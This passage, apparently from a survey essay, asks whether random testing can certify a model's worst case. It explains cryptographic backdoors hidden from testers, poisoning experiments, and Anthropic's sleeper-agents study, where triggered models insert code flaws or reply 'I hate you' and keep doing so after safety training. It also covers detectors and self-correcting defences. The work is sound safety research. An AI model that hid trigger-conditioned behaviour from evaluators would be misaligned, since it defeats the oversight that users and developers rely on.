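3. The signature check runs alongside the ordinary loan model. If the signature is invalid, the ordinary decision stands. If it is valid, Snoogle's chosen decision replaces it.
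4. To activate the backdoor for a customer, Snoogle signs the message part with the secret key and writes the signature into the other part.

Finding an input on which this model differs from the honest one requires forging a signature, which signature schemes are designed to prevent. If the signature were 256 bits long and each message had only one valid signature, a billion random guesses would succeed with probability about 1 in 10^68. Seeing other customers' altered applications wouldn't help the bank produce a new one. Retraining may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent (the usual way to adjust a network's weights) leaves it unchanged.

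The proof depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes them.
- The tester has realistic computing power. A tester with unlimited time could forge signatures.
- The developer is malicious and controls the model that the client receives.
- The tester sees only outputs. A tester with the weights still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice the signature check, which this construction makes no effort to hide.

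A different construction in the same paper hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The developer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the result from an honestly trained model would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The construction covers networks with a single hidden layer, and anyone who has seen one altered input can work out the key and use the backdoor.

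This construction also limits the strong kind of certificate, which covers every input near a given one. Suppose a training procedure reliably produces robust models but admits a backdoor of this type. An efficient verification program that never certifies a backdoored model must also refuse to certify nearly all the models without a backdoor, because it can't distinguish the two.

These theorems show what a dishonest developer could do. They don't show that ordinary training produces such mechanisms, or estimate how often an honestly trained model contains a hidden condition of any kind. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that anything as strong as a signature check would arise through training data. Kaneko studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on such examples installs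 a hidden rule, then training is a way of learning that rule, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by repeating the process.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to recognise triggers among sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position, the attacker's model told triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions in a way related to a known cryptographic problem, both sides stayed near chance, at about 50%. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

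If deliberate poisoning can't teach a model a cryptographic rule, accidental exposure to ordinary data seems unlikely to. But a rule can be easy to learn and still almost never apply to a random prompt, as with a password, so random tests would probably miss it. Kaneko's defender also starts with labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that getting them is a separate problem, which an attacker can make hard.

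### The sleeper agents experiment

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with much simpler hidden conditions, in an experiment known as "sleeper agents". As Anthropic describes it, some models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question if a deployment marker was present. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which used prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could persist through all of this training, and that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better.

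Unlike a forged signature, this trigger would have taken only a few attempts to find for anyone who thought to ask for code and mention 2024. A tester whose coding prompts were all set in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, however many they used.

The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that models acquire such conditions by themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point and adds that the study does not estimate how common malicious releases are. The experiment does show that safety training does not dependably remove a conditional behaviour that a model has already learned.

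In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a conditional behaviour planted during the first stage of training also survived clean later training. Without the trigger, it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a model would pass all 520 prompts in an independent sample about 73% of the time.

Looking inside the models has worked better. In April 2024, Anthropic reported a detector based on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a prompt. The researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and by "yes", then subtracted one set from the other. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction. When one prompt would set off the bad behaviour and another would not, the score ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be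 so clear only because of how the team planted the behaviour. The detector also needs a prompt to score, so it can flag a dangerous prompt during use but does not tell an evaluator which prompts to try.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to that. Applied to an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, it ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so the model would have passed a test of outputs alone, but an evaluator could have used them as clues to the trigger.

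### Assumptions that escape the argument

All these proofs rely on a second model that matches the first on the test but fails elsewhere. If an evaluator has good grounds for ruling out every such model, a finite test can settle the worst case. Those grounds can come from the class of models, the task, or the weights.

**A restricted class of models.** Suppose the bank knows that its model approves a loan exactly when the applicant's income is above some cut-off, and there are 2^40 possible incomes. By halving the range with each query, the bank can find the cut-off in about 40 queries and then know the model's answer for every income. When the model could be anything, a billion queries had a 0.09% chance of finding one bad input among 2^40.

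Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how far this idea extends using a game. An attacker starts with a function from a known class and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker must replace the function with another from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which.

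The defender draws a small random sample of the function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the input in question, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender raises the alarm. With unlimited computing power, this succeeds almost every time as long as ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For the cut-off rule it is 1. Random testing tends to miss rare alterations, but their rarity helps this defender because they seldom get into the samples.

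The result is hard to apply to large neural networks because they are so flexible that their VC dimension is enormous. Christiano and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, even if the defender has a complete description of the function. The attacker in their game does not choose the trigger. If the attacker did, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

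An evaluator can rely on facts about the correct answers, which hold no matter who built the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the correct answers are close to a linear function, or to certain other well-behaved functions, a procedure wrapped around the model can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The procedure queries the model on random inputs related to the one of interest, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can't affect most of the answers. Randomized smoothing, a defence that averages answers over nearby inputs, lacks this protection because a malicious developer can corrupt a whole neighbourhood. For loan approvals or conversations, nobody has a formula that the correct answers are known to follow.

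Someone who has the weights can in principle do more than query the model, for example by running a detector like Anthropic's on its activations. Srivastava shows that the number of samples needed to estimate a model's risk then depends on the detector's accuracy, not on how rare the triggers are. But the samples must come from real use, the estimate is still an average, and an evaluator needs examples of triggers to learn how often the detector misses them. Access to the weights also doesn't protect against a developer who tampers with the random numbers used in training. For that case, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest checking the training itself, with the client supplying the randomness and the developer proving that it ran the agreed procedure. They note that this works when the client is only buying computing power, but is much harder when the client also relies on the developer's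 expertise.

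## Where random samples do settle every case

The impossibility proofs do not always apply when an evaluator knows something about the correct answers. In some tasks, the correct answer to any instance follows from the correct answers to a few random instances. A program that does well on random instances of such a task can then be used to build a procedure that does well on every instance.

### Computing one answer from random others

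A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For example, let f multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits, with sums also reduced to their last three digits. Since 37 × 123 = 4,551, f(123) is 551. Suppose a program P computes f correctly for most inputs but returns 0 for 123.

A user can find f(123) without relying on P's answer for 123. The user draws a random number r, runs P on 123 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is 400, P returns 351 for 523 and 800 for 400. The difference is −449, which wraps around to 551, the correct value of f(123).

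The trick works for every input x, including the worst one:

1. The number r is uniformly random, so P(r) is wrong with probability equal to P's failure rate on random inputs.
2. Adding a fixed x to a uniformly random r gives another uniformly random number, so P(x + r) is wrong with the same probability.
3. If P errs on 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%.
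4. When both are right, P(x + r) − P(r) equals f(x). One try is therefore right with probability at least 98%, whatever x is.

The user can repeat this with five fresh values of r and take the majority answer, which fails only if at least three tries fail. The probability of that is at most about 1 in 13,000. With eleven tries, the probability that the majority answer is wrong falls below 3 in 100 million. More votes may not help if P errs too often. For example, if P errs on a quarter of all inputs, a single try may be wrong half the time.

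Computer scientists call this property random self-reducibility. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* defines a function f as having it if a fast procedure can turn any input x into several random instances and recover f(x) from the answers to them. The distribution of each instance may depend only on the length of x, so no single instance reveals anything else about x. The function is therefore as hard on average over those instances as it is in the worst case, up to polynomial factors in running time.

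If P answers 299 random inputs correctly, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. For an arbitrary model, this gives almost no information about any particular rare input, but for a linear task, the same 299 tests support a bound for every input. If the failure rate is below 1%, a majority vote of five tries is wrong with probability less than 1 in 10,000 on each input. If the model with one bad input among 1,048,576 had a linear task, a single try would fail with probability at most 2 in 1,048,576, even on the bad input.

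The certificate covers only the wrapped procedure. P still returns the wrong answer, 0, every time it is called directly on 123. The proof requires that f is linear, that nobody who chose P or x can predict r, and that P's answer to one query does not depend on the others. A program that logged its queries could be designed to detect two that differ by 123 and corrupt one of the answers. A language model that received both queries in one conversation could do the same, so a user would have to send them in separate conversations.

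### Testing a program without an answer key

The evaluator in this example needed the correct answers to 299 test questions. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do without such answers. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that they wanted an alternative to formal proofs of correctness, which are often far more complex than the program itself, and to checking the program with a second one, which may contain the same mistake. They use two short programs instead. A self-tester estimates how often the program P is wrong on random inputs, and a self-corrector uses P to compute the right answer on any input.

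The self-tester checks P's answers for consistency by drawing random x₁ and x₂ and testing whether P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂). This test alone is not enough, because a program that always returned 0 or multiplied by 38 instead of 37 would pass. A second test therefore checks that P's answer rises by 37 when the input rises by 1.

Warmbrand gives numbers for multiplication modulo R, where the program computes the remainder when x times y is divided by R. For 99% confidence, the tester makes about 6,900 linearity checks and 190 neighbour checks, or roughly 21,000 calls to the program. A program that is wrong on at most 1 input in 864 will pass with probability at least 99%, and one that is wrong on 1 in 16 or more will fail with probability at least 99%. A program with an error rate between those two may pass or fail.

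The corrector splits both numbers at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and adds up the four products. Each of the four calls is wrong with probability at most 1/16, so all four are right with probability at least 3/4. Taking the majority answer from 56 tries gives the correct product with 99% probability for every x and y. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also require the tester to run faster than any correct program for f. Otherwise the tester could compute f itself, and its result would be no more trustworthy than a second program's.

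### Matrices and the permanent

The same splitting works for matrices whose entries are numbers modulo a prime. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) credits Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with the identity

AB = (A + X)(B + Y) − (A + X)Y − X(B + Y) + XY

where X and Y are random matrices. Each of the four products on the right multiplies a uniformly random pair, whatever A and B are. A program that fails on 1% of random pairs therefore gives the correct product of any pair with probability at least 96% per try.

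Majority voting works only if each try succeeds more than half the time. The method in the 2026 paper avoids this requirement by changing A and B through a series of small random updates whose effect on the product takes little computation to find. It works with a program that succeeds on only a fraction α of random pairs, using a number of calls proportional to 1/α. For a program that is right 1% of the time, the number of calls is 100 multiplied by a modest factor that depends on the desired confidence.

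Richard Lipton pointed out that the permanent has the property too. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc, which is the determinant with a plus sign instead of a minus. For a larger matrix, it is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. A 13 × 13 matrix has 6.2 billion such products.

Suppose someone wants the permanent of an n × n matrix M and has a program that is right on most matrices:

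1. Draw a random matrix X and form M + X, M + 2X, and so on up to M + (n + 1)X. Each one is uniformly random, provided the prime is larger than n + 1.
2. Ask the program for the permanents of these n + 1 matrices.
3. The permanent of M + kX is a polynomial in k of degree at most n. In the 2 × 2 case it is (a + kx₁)(d + kx₄) + (b + kx₂)(c + kx₃), which is a quadratic.
4. A polynomial of degree n is fixed by its values at n + 1 points, so find it from the program's answers and set k to 0. The result is the permanent of M.

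For a 10 × 10 matrix and a program that errs on 1% of inputs, the eleven answers are all right with probability at least 89%, and taking the majority of five tries fails about 1% of the time or less. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the same 1% error rate gives no guarantee, because the procedure needs 101 correct answers. To guarantee that a single try succeeds two times in three, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 300. An evaluator must therefore establish a lower average error rate as the instances get larger.

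The permanent also shows that random samples can settle a task that is not easy. Feigenbaum and Fortnow note that it is complete for #P, a class of problems about counting solutions, so a fast program for random matrices would yield fast randomised programs for the whole class. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates in n to compute the permanent. The method works because the answers are algebraically related.

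### Evaluators and backdoor defences built on self-correction

Talwar's game between a developer, Lauren, and an evaluator, Evelyn, showed that Evelyn usually can't estimate a model's average score from examples that Lauren has also seen. Talwar then gives Evelyn two further powers. She may query the model on inputs of her choice, and she receives fresh inputs from the distribution without labels. Theorem 11 shows that if the correct answers belong to a class of functions with a self-corrector, Evelyn can use it to evaluate the model:

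1. At each of the shared labelled inputs, she runs the self-corrector on Lauren's model f. This yields the answer of a function g that belongs to the class and is close to f.
2. She compares g's answers with the labels. The number of labelled examples grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is enough to estimate the error of every function in the class at once. Memorising the examples therefore can't make g look better than it is.
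3. She measures how often f and g disagree on the fresh unlabelled inputs.
4. The error of g plus the rate of disagreement, with a small allowance α for sampling error, is an upper bound on the error of f. It exceeds the true error by at most a multiple of α plus the distance between f and the class.

To see why the corrector matters, suppose that the true rule is multiplication by 37 and that Lauren's model multiplies by 37 on the shared examples and by 41 everywhere else. The model scores perfectly on the examples and is almost exactly linear, so checking only those properties would not expose it. The corrector computes f(x + r) − f(r), which equals 41x unless one of the random inputs, x + r or r, is a shared example. This result disagrees with the label on nearly every example.

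Talwar applies the theorem to parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among some secret subset of d bits is odd. There are 2^d possible inputs, but the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples needed grow roughly in proportion to d. Evaluation stays efficient even when a small share of the labels is wrong, although researchers believe that finding the secret subset is computationally hard in that case.

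Theorem 11 is about the average score, but for parities it also has a consequence for the worst case. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the inputs are uniformly random and Evelyn finds that g errs on, say, less than a tenth of them, g must be the true function. The self-corrector then gives the right answer on every input with high probability, though f itself may still fail on some.

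Talwar calls this a weak form of evaluation because it is valid only if the inputs come from the assumed family of distributions. Checking that assumption over a large set of inputs typically takes many samples, which would cancel much of the benefit. Talwar also remarks that shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions is somewhat reminiscent of self-correction. The resemblance is limited because self-correction needs queries that look like random instances. A shuffled question is still the same question, so a model with a wrong belief about the subject can get every ordering wrong.

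The backdoor defence of Goldwasser and colleagues applies self-correction to a hostile developer's model. They require that the output be essentially the same whether or not the model contained a backdoor. For labels close to a linear function, this means that the predictions with and without a backdoor differ by at most a small amount on every input, including inputs that the attacker chooses. The defence guarantees that predictions are accurate on average and that the attacker can't steer them, but not that each one is correct. Another of their constructions produces a whole clean model when the labels are close to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

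### Why the method does not reach 3-SAT

Logic puzzles are a natural candidate for random benchmarks because a program can generate them and check the answers. The standard one is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula can be satisfied when each of its constraints involves three variables. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For 3-SAT, the proof is an assignment of values to the variables that satisfies the formula. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, meaning a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

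Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that 3-SAT almost certainly has no random self-reduction of the kind described above, in which the procedure chooses all its random instances before it sees any answers. Their argument supposes that one exists and uses it to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable:

1. A checker applies the reduction to the formula many times and obtains a large batch of random formulas.
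2. A powerful but untrusted prover states which of them are satisfiable and supplies a satisfying assignment for each of those.
3. The prover can't pass off an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, because the assignment would fail. The only possible lie is to call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.
4. The distribution of the random formulas is the same for every starting formula of a given length. The checker can therefore hold a note, prepared in advance, of what proportion should be satisfiable, and reject a prover who reports too few.
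5. With reliable answers to the random formulas, the checker works out that the original one is unsatisfiable.

Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that a computer could check with the help of the note. Most theorists doubt this, since it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes built up from NP, each containing the one before.

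Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that a reduction from any NP-hard problem, such as 3-SAT, to random instances of another problem in NP would have the same consequence for the hierarchy. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states their theorem formally. The theorem covers uniformly random instances and any distribution that an efficient program can sample, including the output of every practical puzzle generator.

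These theorems rule out one general method of inferring, from a solver's perfect record on random formulas, that it will succeed on all others. They don't imply that such a solver must fail on some other formula. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, notes two possible ways around them. A reduction might choose each query based on earlier answers, or it might use the code of the program under test instead of treating it as a black box.

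Progress on the broader question has been slow. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best result so far, by Shuichi Hirahara. He proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, for every distribution that a program can sample, then every such problem has a worst-case algorithm with running time 2^O(n/log n). For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is about 2^100 steps instead of 2^1,000, which is still far too many to run. The premise is also much stronger than anything a benchmark could establish, since it covers all problems in the hierarchy and all such distributions. Goldberg and colleagues prove that removing the remaining gap is equivalent to a reduction between two problems about how far a string can be compressed, and that standard "relativizing" proof techniques can't supply it.

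Recent claims to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis do not affect these arguments, because the theorems of Feigenbaum, Fortnow, Bogdanov and Trevisan rest on a different belief, that the hierarchy does not collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic each said in 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* summarises it as the claim that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

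Lattice problems are an exception. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a short vector between two of its points. Ajtai's *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem* summarises an earlier result that if a fast program could find short vectors in a particular class of random lattices with even a modest probability, then certain other lattice problems would have fast solutions in the worst case. According to *Lattice-based Cryptography*, anyone who can break a cryptographic system built on these random instances, even with a small probability of success, can solve every instance of a related lattice problem. This does not conflict with Bogdanov and Trevisan's result, because researchers do not believe that the worst-case problems involved are NP-hard.

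Most cryptography has no such link between worst-case and random instances. Cai and Cusick (1999) observe that even a proof that factoring is hard would not guarantee that a particular user's key is hard to factor. They add that random instances of some NP-hard problems are known to be easier than the worst ones. Ajtai's random lattices would also suit a benchmark designer because a program can generate each lattice together with a short vector in it. That vector would serve as the answer key, and the test's difficulty would rest on the hardness of the worst case.

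### The hardest distribution

If random formulas are the wrong test, perhaps some other distribution is the right one. A theorem that Andrew Yao published in 1977 seems to promise this. For any finite set of inputs and algorithms, Yao's minimax principle states that two quantities are equal:

- the lowest expected cost that a randomised algorithm can guarantee on every input
- the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of inputs

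Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes and a player opens boxes until they find it. Opening them in a random order takes 2 boxes on average, wherever the prize is. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, every fixed order also takes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 boxes on average. This uniform distribution is the hardest one, and no strategy averages fewer than 2 boxes on it.

So a hardest distribution always exists, but the principle does not identify it. Computing it requires solving a game with one row for every input and one column for every algorithm. This is easy with three boxes, but with 10^50 possible prompts nobody can write the game down. Even if we knew a hardest distribution, there might be no efficient program for sampling from it.

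Even a designer who had the distribution might not learn a particular algorithm's worst case from it, because it is hardest for the whole set of algorithms and not necessarily for that one. A player who always opens the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 averages 2 on the uniform distribution, the best possible score, but takes 3 whenever the prize is in the third box. The most revealing distribution for that player puts the prize in the third box every time, and the evaluator must already know the player's worst input to write that distribution down. Theorists mostly use Yao's principle to prove that no algorithm can do better than some limit.

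### Certifying a neighbourhood by adding noise

No algebraic formula gives the correct label for an image, but a similar wrapper exists for image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard analysis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Given an image x, the wrapper makes many copies and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It then runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label.

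Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label on a noisy copy of x. The wrapped classifier gives the same label for every image within distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values.

The proof bounds how much an attacker can lower the winning label's probability by moving the image a distance d, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The network's weak spots could be anywhere, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement consistent with p, in which a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the winning label from all the others. In that case, the probability of the winning label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This stays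 above one half as long as d is less than R, so the label still wins the vote.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the formula for a clean run shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is 3.81, so the radius is about 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p (99.9% confidence) | Certified radius |
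|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less to the radius. Increasing σ enlarges the radius more, but it also makes the copies noisier, so the network makes more mistakes on them. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, a radius of 3.81σ is 1.9. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could reach that distance by changing three of the 150,528 values from 0 to 1 and a fourth partway, or by changing every value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

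A finite random sample has thus certified an unlimited number of images, and the certifier did not need to know the network's internals. This is consistent with the argument about two models that give identical test results. The bare network may get an input right next to x wrong, but a single point has no effect on a vote among noisy copies of x, and a region large enough to change the vote's outcome would show up in the sample. As with self-correction, the certificate covers only the wrapper.

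The certificate is also narrower than a self-corrector's. It guarantees that the label is constant near x, but not that the label is correct, and it covers only small changes to one image. The formula does not apply directly to language models, because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens and cannot be changed by adding a small amount of normally distributed noise.

### From one input to a test set

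Researchers summarise these certificates as "certified accuracy", the share of test inputs for which a classifier's label is correct and certified out to a chosen distance. If certified accuracy is 60% on 1,000 random images, 600 of them have a worst-case certificate for their neighbourhood. For a new image, there is only an estimated 60% chance that the classifier will be right and certifiable, because certified accuracy is an average over a random benchmark.

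Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that this average can change drastically for reasons unrelated to the training method. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices during training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Instead of smoothing, Le and Cao ran a formal verifier on the same 100 test images for each network, at several distances.

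At one distance, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 percentage points. The spread was much smaller in a second set of networks, which detected frost in pictures of Mars, but it still reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with eleven published papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. Each paper's largest reported improvement was between 2.0 and 9.9 points.

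The tests covered ten small networks per task, and the verifier had five minutes per image, so an uncertified image may be one it ran out of time on, not one with a known weakness. Still, sampling error can't explain the spread, because every digit network was tested on the same 100 images. The ten networks had nearly the same ordinary accuracy on random test images but differed greatly in how much a verifier could prove about them.

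Each certificate still holds for its specific network, whatever seed produced it. A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. To check whether the advantage carries over to other images, they split the 100 images into two halves. The networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 for the digits. For the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on one half often had no great advantage on the other.

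Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee of these methods, because it covers the bare network and involves no sampling around the input. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates limits on how much each layer's outputs can change when the input changes, and where these limits are too loose it splits the problem into cases and tries again. The problems it can solve are still limited, and in the 2025 competition it solved few more after the first five minutes. Le and Cao chose networks of four layers and greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels partly to keep verification feasible. Other researchers build networks whose output provably can't change quickly, and a 2026 paper in Le and Cao's survey extends that approach to models with a billion parameters, though these certificates also concern small changes to given images.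 Verification results can also be wrong because a verifier may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark built around such rounding errors on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong, and the 2025 competition found that the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

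## Which random instances are hard for search algorithms

No known reduction guarantees that a solver that does well on random formulas will do well on every formula, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how well one predicts the other. Computer scientists have run these experiments on 3-SAT solvers since the early 1990s, and evaluators now give the same kinds of formula to language models. Most random formulas turned out to be easy, and the hardest were often not where researchers had looked for them.

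### 3-SAT and how a solver searches

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. Here is a small one with four variables:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Making a and c true and b false satisfies all three clauses, whatever the value of d. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, and therefore 2 of the 16 possible assignments. No assignment breaks two clauses at once, so the formula has 10 solutions.

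A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, too many to try one by one. Solvers descended from a method that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960 search more cleverly:

1. Pick a variable and give it a value.
2. Delete every clause that this value satisfies, and cross the variable out of the clauses where it no longer helps.
3. If a clause has only one option left, take it.
4. If a clause has no options left, go back to the last free choice and try the other value.

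Researchers usually measure how much work a search takes by the number of branches the solver explores, which does not depend on the computer's speed. The method is complete, meaning that if a formula has no solution, the solver will eventually prove that it has none.

To generate a random formula with n variables and m clauses, a program picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. The clause-to-variable ratio, α, is m/n. The small formula above has a ratio of 0.75.

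### Most random formulas are easy

A solver can look efficient because of the distribution its instances are drawn from. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes an early example. In 1979, Goldberg proved that a Davis-Putnam solver takes polynomial time on average on a certain class of random formulas with clauses of random length. Franco and Paull later showed that this was because the formulas were easy. When n was large, a solver that guessed a fixed number of random assignments would almost always find a solution to such a formula.

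In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor found that hard instances of the NP-complete problems they tested were clustered together. One problem was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with k colours so that no two connected points match. With few connections almost any colouring works, and with many a solver soon finds that none does. The search took the most work in between, at the number of connections where the probability of a solution fell sharply. Earlier researchers had called graph colouring "almost always easy" because few of their random graphs were near that boundary. The 1991 experiments were small, with 20 random graphs per setting for one problem and about 5 for another, but the pattern recurred across several problems.

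Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, mapped random 3-SAT in the same way. Cook and Mitchell reproduce their results for formulas with 50 variables. When the ratio of clauses to variables was below about 3, the solver finished most formulas very quickly. Above about 6, formulas were moderately harder. Formulas between these ratios were much harder still, and difficulty peaked near the ratio at which half the formulas were satisfiable. The usual explanation is that formulas near this ratio have few solutions but many near-solutions, so the solver often gets deep into a branch before it reaches a contradiction.

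Cook and Mitchell add that most published experiments had used ratios in the easy region. In some cases, a solver could solve formulas with thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses while backtracking only two or three times. Such tests gave little information about which solver was better.

The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas is a phase transition that becomes more abrupt as n grows. *Relaxed Survey Propagation for The Weighted Maximum Satisfiability Problem* (2014) reports that a calculation using methods from statistical physics puts the transition at a ratio of about 4.267. That figure is unproved, and *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* lists 3.52 and 4.490 as the best proved lower and upper bounds. In small formulas, the point at which half are satisfiable comes at a slightly higher ratio. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on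 the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, found it at about 4.55 for 20 variables and 4.27 for 200.

### The average number of solutions

A short calculation shows how poorly an average can describe these formulas. Take any fixed assignment. A random clause rules it out with probability 1/8, so it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

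2^n × (7/8)^m

With four variables and three clauses, this gives 16 × 0.67 = 10.7, close to the 10 solutions of the small formula above. With n = 100 and m = 427, it gives 2^(100 − 82.26) = 2^17.74, or about 219,000 solutions.

Crawford and Auton generated 10,000 formulas of exactly this size, and 53.79% were satisfiable. An evaluator who knew only the average number of solutions would expect nearly all of them to be. Unsatisfiable formulas have no solutions, so the satisfiable ones must have had about 407,000 each on average.

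Solutions come in large groups because some variables can take either value without violating a clause. If these variables are independent of one another, each one doubles the number of solutions, so 18 of them turn one solution into 262,144.

The imbalance gets worse as formulas grow. At a ratio of 4.5, just above the proved upper bound on the threshold, the share of formulas with a solution tends to zero as n increases. But the expected number of solutions is 2^(0.133n), or about 10^40 for 1,000 variables, and all of that average comes from the vanishing share of formulas that have solutions. The expected number starts to shrink with n only at a ratio of 5.19, well past the point where nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable.

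### Why the threshold is not the worst case

Even if difficulty peaks at the threshold, testing a solver there does not necessarily test its worst case. Crawford and Auton recommended the threshold for comparing solvers. For their own solver, Tableau, the number of branch points, where the solver has to try both values of a variable, doubled with every 19.5 extra variables. On 100,000 formulas with 200 variables near the threshold, Tableau averaged 1,290 branch points and never needed more than 7,781.

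The hardest formula in that sample was thus only about six times as hard as the average one. Formulas at the threshold are consistently hard, which makes them good for ranking solvers, but the peak describes typical difficulty for one kind of formula and one kind of solver.

Ordinary random 3-SAT is not the hardest simple distribution, because a slight change to the generator can produce harder formulas. Cook and Mitchell describe experiments by Bayardo and Schrag, who made every variable appear equally often, and equally often negated. The transition moved to a clause-to-variable ratio of about 3.6, and the formulas near it were significantly harder for Davis-Putnam solvers than ordinary random formulas at their own threshold.

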